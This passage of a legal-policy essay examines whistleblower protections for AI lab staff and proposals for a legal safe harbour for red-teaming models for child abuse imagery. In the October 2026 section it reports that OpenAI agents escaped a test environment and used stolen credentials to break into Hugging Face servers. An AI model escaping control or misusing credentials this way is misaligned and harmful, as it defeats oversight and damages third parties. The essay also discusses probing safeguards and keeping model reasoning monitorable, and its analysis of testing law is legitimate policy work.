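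The danger must be a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Risks from information that is already public in a similar form do not count.

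The engineer with the biological weapons log would meet these conditions if the answer went beyond public sources. A colleague who found that the model wrote excellent attack code for human hackers would not meet them, because a person would be directing the attack. LawAI points out that this exclusion applies no matter how large the attack is. An employee who found that an image model produced child abuse images would not meet the conditions either, and would have to report a suspected violation of law under section 1102.5 instead.

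Employees who are not "covered" can also report violations of law, and SB 53 created new violations to report. It prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. These rules also make the trade secret immunity easier to use, since an engineer who believes her company has misled the public about its safeguards can now cite a suspected violation of law.

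SB 53 protects reports about catastrophic risks made to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. Developers may not enforce a contract that prevents these reports. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the reporting employee every month and share reports with its directors every quarter. SB 53 does not protect disclosure to the press or a private evaluator, even in an emergency.

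An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a court for a quick order against the company. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to her treatment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way anyway. This burden matters because employers can usually offer another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the prospect of a lawsuit is the main deterrent.

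### The federal bill and the EU rules

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect reports of illegal conduct, of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 deaths or come from a violation of law.

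Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss among the possible recipients of a report under the bill. An employee who won a claim under it could get the job back with double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have backed the bill. In June 2026, however, it was still in the committee it was sent to on the day it was introduced. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

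The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since August 2, 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores a dangerous output may be breaking the law.

| | California | Proposed federal Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it protects | Employees | Employees, former employees and contractors | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others |
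| Danger that breaks no law | Catastrophic risk, if a covered employee reports it | Substantial and specific danger | Not by itself |
| Report to a private evaluator | No | No | Not as such |
| Disclosure to the press | No | No | In limited circumstances |

The directive allows public disclosure if the authorities have not acted on a report within a set period, usually three months, or if the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. It also protects employees against the contract and trade secret claims that SB 53 and the American immunity deal with separately. An employee who reasonably believed that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality rule. If the employer then dismisses her, it has to prove it had other grounds.

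### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By October 1 OpenAI had fired both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

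OpenAI attributed the firings to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the firings to METR.

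Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them.

Balesni was working on a different project, seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep their models monitorable, which broadly means that people can still check a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department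 to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

Both accounts may be partly true. Korbak could have broken a confidentiality rule while believing that his job allowed what he did, particularly if the rule was new. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the messages and the policy. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect.

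### Which laws could apply

On the known facts, none of these laws clearly protects the three researchers. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of stealing trade secrets. If it did, the federal immunity would probably not cover messages to METR, though OpenAI's permission might defeat the claim.

They were probably covered employees under SB 53, assuming California law governed their contracts, but METR is not a protected recipient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. His view is reasonable when an employee picks the evaluator herself, because the company cannot check how that evaluator stores secrets, but it is less convincing when the company has hired the evaluator to investigate the company. If employees can lose their jobs for being too frank with METR, its reports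 will be less reliable.

The researchers might have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni discussed his project with board members and senior executives. If he gave a manager information about a specific catastrophic danger, and this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. But according to the letter, senior staff supported the project, which makes retaliation harder to show. Wang's account of the email does not involve reporting a danger.

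The federal bill is not law, and it would not cover reports to METR either. The EU directive would apply only if one of the three had worked under the law of an EU country, and even then METR is not a public authority.

An OpenAI employee who now wants to report misleading safety claims can do so much more safely by confidentially giving relevant evidence to California's Attorney General. The employee could then rely on both section 1102.5 and the trade secret immunity. The Attorney General subpoenaed the company around the time of the dismissals and sued it in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

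### Protection from dismissal is not permission to hold the material

Whistleblower laws mainly restrict employers and do not clearly allow an employee to keep or send material that is itself illegal. Section 1833(b) expressly does not authorise an act "that is otherwise prohibited by law". SB 53 has no clause on illegal material. The EU directive frees an employee from liability for obtaining information, unless obtaining it was a separate crime.

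Suppose an employee in California learns that his company's image model has produced hundreds of child abuse images and that managers have told staff not to report them. If he tells the Attorney General, the company cannot lawfully fire him for it. But copying the images onto a memory stick or emailing them could still be a crime. It is uncertain whether the immunity for providers covers an employee who reports against the company's orders. The defence for people with fewer than three images would not apply, because he would have hundreds.

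It is sensible for the employee to consult a lawyer, but he should not send the lawyer the images, since being a lawyer did not protect Dean Boland. The employee should instead describe what he saw, record the file names and where the company stores them, and let investigators collect the files. He should be equally careful with weapons information, because sending it to an evaluator abroad might be an illegal export.

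## Proposals for a US safe harbour

Proposals to protect people who test AI models for CSAM differ mainly in who would grant the protection. Congress can offer much more protection than a prosecutor or a state can.

### Riana Pfefferkorn's four options

Riana Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the Stanford study on legal risk, described four options to Mithani: a narrow federal statute, a "comfort letter" from the Justice Department, an executive order, and private agreements between the department and individual companies.

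Pfefferkorn (2026) prefers a statute and made her case in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, published in the *New York Times* during the Grok scandal. Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) quotes her call for Congress to "get to work on a legal safe harbor" for responsible testing. She compared AI with computer security, where the Justice Department did not promise to spare good-faith researchers from charges until after major hacks by Russia.

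Only a statute can bind future administrations, and it could also bar state charges and private lawsuits, as section 2258B already does for companies that report abuse images. Pfefferkorn suggested a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote. But that Act required companies to keep evidence for longer, which is easy to support. A bill letting companies generate abuse images would be harder to explain to voters, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced one.

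A comfort letter would be quicker. Like the Justice Department's 2022 policy on hacking, it would tell federal prosecutors not to charge people whose tests met certain conditions. It would need to cover the main CSAM statutes and the obscenity statute, section 1466A, because Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that she had seen the department use section 1466A in at least half a dozen cases over wholly AI-generated images.

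A later administration could withdraw the comfort letter, which is a bigger problem here than it is for hacking. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a hacking charge or a charge under section 1466A, but there is no time limit for a charge under section 2252A. A tester who relied on the letter in 2027 would therefore depend on prosecutors' restraint for the rest of her life. If they charged her, she could argue that it was unfair to punish her for trusting an official assurance. American courts sometimes accept this argument when an official has told someone that their conduct is legal, but the letter would probably say only that prosecutors would not bring a case.

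An executive order has the same weakness. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a report that noted the legal barriers to red-teaming for CSAM and called for more research on how to do it. An order can't change the criminal law, but it could direct law enforcement agencies to use their existing power to test models for CSAM.

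Private agreements could suit a few large developers. Pfefferkorn objects that they don't scale, since a start-up or university is unlikely to get one. They may bind only the prosecutors who sign them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Jeffrey Epstein's agreement with prosecutors in Florida did not prevent prosecutors in New York from charging Ghislaine Maxwell. A court might also refuse to enforce a promise not to prosecute future crimes.

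A letter, an order or an agreement would not stop a private lawsuit either. Dean Boland had an agreement with federal prosecutors and still had to pay $300,000 to the girls whose photographs he had altered.

### Arkansas's exception for adversarial testing

Arkansas has enacted its own exception as part of an act that extended the state's CSAM offences to realistic AI-generated images. The governor signed the act on April 22, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse*.

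The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) exempts material "generated as part of adversarial testing conducted in good faith", if the purpose is to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems generating sexual images of children. Adversarial testing means red-teaming or a similar exercise "in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer". The exemption does not cover anyone who tests "for personal or exploitative purposes".

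The exception is narrower than it first appears:

- It applies to an "interactive computer service", a term from federal internet law for services that give multiple users access to a server. A company that runs a public chatbot probably qualifies, but a professor with a model on her laptop probably doesn't. The text does not mention the company's staff, although the exclusion for personal purposes would make little sense if no individual had protection.
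- The developer has to cooperate, so the exception does not protect a test that the company doesn't want.
- It covers two groups of offences but not a third in the same act, which concerns people who send statements by computer to solicit sexual images of children, among other purposes. A prosecutor could argue that a prompt is such a statement.

Mithani refers to "some states, like Arkansas", but a second example is hard to find. The Wyoming Legislature's *HB0102* (2026) gives AI developers immunity only from paying damages when someone else uses their system to break the law or cause harm. It would not help a red team that generated an abuse image itself. A developer that never looked for the problem still has the immunity unless it knew or intended that the system's main purpose would be illegal, so the immunity may even weaken the incentive to test.

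Other states could pass laws like Arkansas's. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Stanford CIS (2025) reads it as leaving states free to act against AI-generated CSAM.

### Why a state cannot stop a federal charge

The federal government and the states have separate criminal laws, and both can prosecute the same act. Arkansas can decide what counts as a crime under its own law, but the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that federal drug law still applied to patients who grew or used cannabis legally under California law.

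Federal prosecutors could therefore charge a tester in Little Rock with producing an obscene image even if she met every condition in the Arkansas act. They might choose not to, since the exception shows that a legislature considers such tests useful.

One state's exception does not bind another state. A tester in Arkansas who uses a server in Virginia and works with a colleague in Texas may have to consider all three states' laws as well as federal law. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a count of 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM in August 2025. Protecting testers one state at a time would take dozens of exceptions, whereas Congress could override all the state offences in one statute.

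### OpenAI's blueprint and the outside tester

OpenAI's April 2026 document is a set of policy proposals that the company calls a blueprint. OpenAI helps to chair an AI task force run by an association of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, who also chair it, welcomed the proposals. Two of them affect testers directly:

1. Attempt liability. States should make clear that it is a crime to try to generate CSAM, even if the model refuses.
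2. A safe harbour. States should protect good-faith efforts to detect and report CSAM, preserve evidence, and "conduct safety research and red-teaming".

OpenAI also asks federal policymakers for clear protection for "good-faith image-based red teaming", with the Justice Department involved.

Attempt liability would let the police act against someone who repeatedly tried and failed to get past a model's filters. But OpenAI presents the safe harbour as protection for "providers" and doesn't say whether outsiders would qualify. It also recommends that AI systems detect "repeated probing or iterative refinement intended to bypass safeguards", which red-teamers also do.

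Suppose a state adopted both proposals but limited the safe harbour to providers and their staff. A university researcher then tests a public image generator without asking the company:

1. She sends 300 versions of a forbidden request. The model refuses all of them, which is good news about its safety.
2. The company's software flags her account for repeated probing, and an employee reviews it.
3. The company reports her to NCMEC and includes her prompts and account details, as OpenAI recommends.
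4. A state prosecutor receives evidence of 300 attempts and does not need an image to bring charges.

A company employee who sent the same prompts would be protected. The researcher would be worse off than before the reform, because her lawyer could no longer argue that it was unclear whether the state's law on attempts covered refused prompts. The company might also sue her. In July 2026 Techdirt reported that xAI had sued a user over abuse images made with Grok while itself facing lawsuits over such images.

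The employee who reviews the account could prevent this outcome, since OpenAI wants companies to intervene when behaviour "indicates exploitative intent". But a reviewer can rarely tell from prompts alone why someone wrote them. Letting outsiders register a test before starting would be more reliable, because the company and NCMEC could then look up the account.

The proposed limits on the safe harbour also need revision. OpenAI says it should not shield "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Generating the image is unlawful unless the safe harbour applies, so a statute that copied this wording might protect nobody. The exclusion for negligence is stricter than section 2258B, which lets a provider keep its immunity after a careless mistake in a report.

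### The Cornyn and Kim bill on training data

Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*, the bill would have NIST, the US standards institute, write voluntary guidelines for finding and removing known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data. Companies that followed the guidelines in good faith would receive legal protection. The bill would also fund research on detecting CSAM automatically.

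The bill addresses a real problem, because a developer that searches its data for abuse images may find that it possesses some. It is unclear whether the bill would help an independent developer like Mark Russo, who lost his Google account because of his test dataset, or whether it would protect companies from criminal charges as well as lawsuits.

The bill provides no safe harbour for red-teaming, so a company could follow every guideline and still commit a crime by testing the finished model. Cleaning the data also doesn't fully determine what images the model can generate, as the glasses experiments showed.

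Congress seems more willing to protect people who hold existing CSAM than people who generate new material. The Senate has passed *S. 3023*, which would limit the liability of certain organisations that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. The REPORT Act gave similar protection to NCMEC's vendors.

### Whether the frontier AI bills protect evaluators

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news outlet Transformer. None appears to protect evaluators from criminal liability for what a test produces.

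The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes incident reporting, civil penalties and outside checks on companies' work, but does not mention legal protection for the people who would carry out those checks. The sponsors had published an outline and were still asking experts for comments, which meant they could still add this protection.

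An earlier draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), helps to explain the omission. It provides for licensed outside auditors and protects whistleblowers, but its table of contents lists no testing safe harbour. The auditors would check how developers manage catastrophic risks, which the draft defines much as California's SB 53 does. American law seldom makes it a crime to question a model about weapons or cyberattacks and keep the answers, so an auditor could do most of this work without immunity. The exception is testing directly whether a model will produce abuse images.

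An official title might not protect AI evaluators either. In Boland's case, the Sixth Circuit refused to infer an exemption for expert witnesses that Congress had not written. A court could likewise refuse to infer one for evaluators from a general power to evaluate models.

### How the proposals compare

The table leaves out the frontier bills because they appear to contain no safe harbour for testers. It includes a recommendation by Kale and colleagues that policymakers let vetted institutions test models for CSAM in a limited and secure way. A dash means the proposal's known terms do not address the point.

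| | Pfefferkorn's statute | Arkansas's exception | OpenAI's state safe harbour | Cornyn and Kim's bill | Kale and colleagues' recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Possibly only a company's employees and contractors | Interactive computer services working with an AI developer | Providers; outsiders unclear | Companies that follow the guidelines | Vetted institutions |
| Harms covered | AI-generated CSAM | AI-generated CSAM, as state law defines it | Child sexual exploitation, including CSAM | Known CSAM in training data | AI-generated CSAM |
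| Permitted acts | Red-teaming | Generating images in a good-faith test | Detection, reporting, preserving evidence, red-teaming | Finding and removing images | Testing what a model can generate |
| Storage and deletion | – | – | Allows preservation for investigations | Removal from training data | Secure, with details left open |
| Reporting duty | – | – | Protects reporting but adds no duty | – | – |
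| Oversight | The company, through its contracts | The developer's involvement | Justice Department role in the federal request | NIST writes the guidelines | Vetting in advance |
| Civil suits | – | – | Refers to "unintended liability" | Unspecified legal protection | – |

None of the proposals sets a deadline for deleting test images. Congress could use the REPORT Act's security rules for NCMEC's vendors to supply much of what the proposals lack. A new statute would also have to specify how NCMEC should handle reports of test images, since a provider's existing duty to report would otherwise continue.

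Civil suits are an important gap because the risk of them may grow. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026. The bill would let people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves, in some cases targeting anyone who knowingly produced or solicited one. That could affect a tester who uses photographs of real adults without their consent.

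### An employee, a contractor, an academic and a victim

These proposals would best protect an employee who runs a planned test on company computers. Pfefferkorn's statute would cover her, and OpenAI's safe harbour probably would too. If she repeated the test at home on her own account, she would look much more like an ordinary user, and a well-drafted statute should not protect her.

Contractors might have trouble proving that they qualify. Pfefferkorn would include people who have a contract with the AI company, but a worker hired through a staffing firm may have a contract only with that firm. Congress could solve this by covering anyone who tests under the developer's written instructions. A US law could not protect a contractor in another country from that country's criminal law.

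An academic could qualify under Pfefferkorn's approach by signing a contract with a developer, but the developer could choose which academics test its models and might restrict what they publish. A contract with one company would not cover tests of a competitor's model. Kale and colleagues' recommendation would allow vetting universities, which is better for independent research. It is also the only approach in the table that could easily cover open models whose developers have no interest in cooperating.

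Suppose a woman discovers that an image generator has made a sexual image from her childhood photograph. The REPORT Act gives her immunity for reporting the image to NCMEC. But if the company tells her it has fixed the problem and she tries the same photograph again to check, none of the proposals would clearly protect her, even though she is the person in the picture. She shouldn't have to run the test herself, so it would be better to let her ask a vetted institution to run it and tell her the result.

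### Offenders posing as testers

Mithani reports a fear that offenders would pretend to be safety workers. An offender can already make the images without a safe harbour, by downloading an open model and telling nobody. A safe harbour would give him an excuse if the police caught him, so the danger depends on how easily they could check that excuse.

Steven Anderegg, the software engineer whom prosecutors accuse of making abuse images on his laptop, would probably fail Arkansas's conditions because, on the government's account, he was not running a service for other users or working with a developer. But an offender could set up a small website with his own image model and claim to be both the service and the developer. Requiring each test to be registered in advance would defeat that claim, because the offender would have to describe the test to officials before he knew that anyone suspected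 him.

Limiting protection to employees and contractors excludes outsiders, but an offender could still join a red team to get the images. Companies would need to keep the images on secure machines, record who opens each file and have a second person present for direct tests. These controls would not stop every offender, but they would make secretly copying an image much riskier than taking one from a private computer, so most offenders would find a red team an unattractive place to look for material.

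### Harm to children and testers

A test image can harm a child even if nobody publishes it. In Partnership on AI's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Stanford researchers write that "the harm is done as soon as the content is created". Kale and colleagues warn that offenders train models on existing abuse images to imitate particular victims. An abuse victim could reasonably object to a company using her likeness again, even to repair a filter.

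Most tests don't need a real child's photograph, so a safe harbour could forbid testers from uploading one. It could make an exception for adults who volunteer pictures of themselves as children. The ban would not remove all the risk, because a model trained on real abuse images might reproduce a victim's face without being prompted to. If a tester or NCMEC recognised the face, the test should stop. The victim should also keep the right to sue if the tester broke the storage rules and the image leaked.

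With those limits, a few encrypted images from a test do less harm than leaving the same weakness for thousands of users to find. Victims might still disagree, so legislators should ask them before deciding. Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies consult survivors about using partly cleaned training data.

Testers also risk trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder from seeing CSAM and from trying to think like an offender, according to Kale and colleagues. Software can reduce how much they have to see. If 1,000 prompts produce ten illegal images and a detection tool finds them, a person might need to look at only those ten and a sample of the rest. The law could make counselling and the right to refuse such work conditions of the safe harbour. These conditions should apply to contractors too, since companies could otherwise pass the most distressing work to the people with the least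 support.

### Favours to large companies

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see a testing safe harbour as "just helping Big Tech". They have some reason to be suspicious. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. OpenAI would also benefit from the safe harbour it proposes.

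A statute could permit testing a model without permitting the release of an unsafe one. It could protect the person who runs the test and leave the company fully liable for what its customers later make with the model. It should also let courts see the test results, so that a company that found a serious weakness and released the model anyway cannot hide the evidence.

The objection is more convincing against a safe harbour limited to employees and contractors. Large companies could then test their own models and choose which outsiders could do so, while their critics would still risk prosecution. This drawback of Pfefferkorn's safeguard against impostors is another reason to let vetted outsiders register.

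### Whether optional tests would make models safer

A company that doesn't want to test could ignore the safe harbour. Pixel Envy agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making Grok safer.

In its *Safe AI for Kids Act Model Bill One Pager* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes requiring conversational AI systems to pass an evaluation by an outside, state-assigned evaluator before public release. The evaluation would cover sexual exploitation, among other subjects. Much of this testing could be lawful, such as checking whether a chatbot flirts with a user who says she is 12. But the state could not authorise its evaluator to break federal law by generating abuse images, so fully testing a chatbot that also makes pictures would still require action by Congress.

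A voluntary safe harbour would put some pressure on reluctant companies to test. They could no longer cite the criminal law as a reason not to, and a victim suing over a generated image could ask why the company had not used the available protection. That pressure would be weaker in a state like Wyoming, where developers have broad immunity from damages for other people's misuse.

### Whether indirect tests are enough

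The indirect tests that some developers already run reveal little about whether a model's filters will stop a determined user. If those tests were good enough, Congress would have little reason to let anyone make illegal images.

Congress could require testers to try lawful methods first and explain what they still need to know. A developer whose model cannot draw people would have no reason to generate an abuse image, but one comparing two filters on a capable image model would have a much better case for doing so. It could ask for permission to make only as many images as the comparison required.
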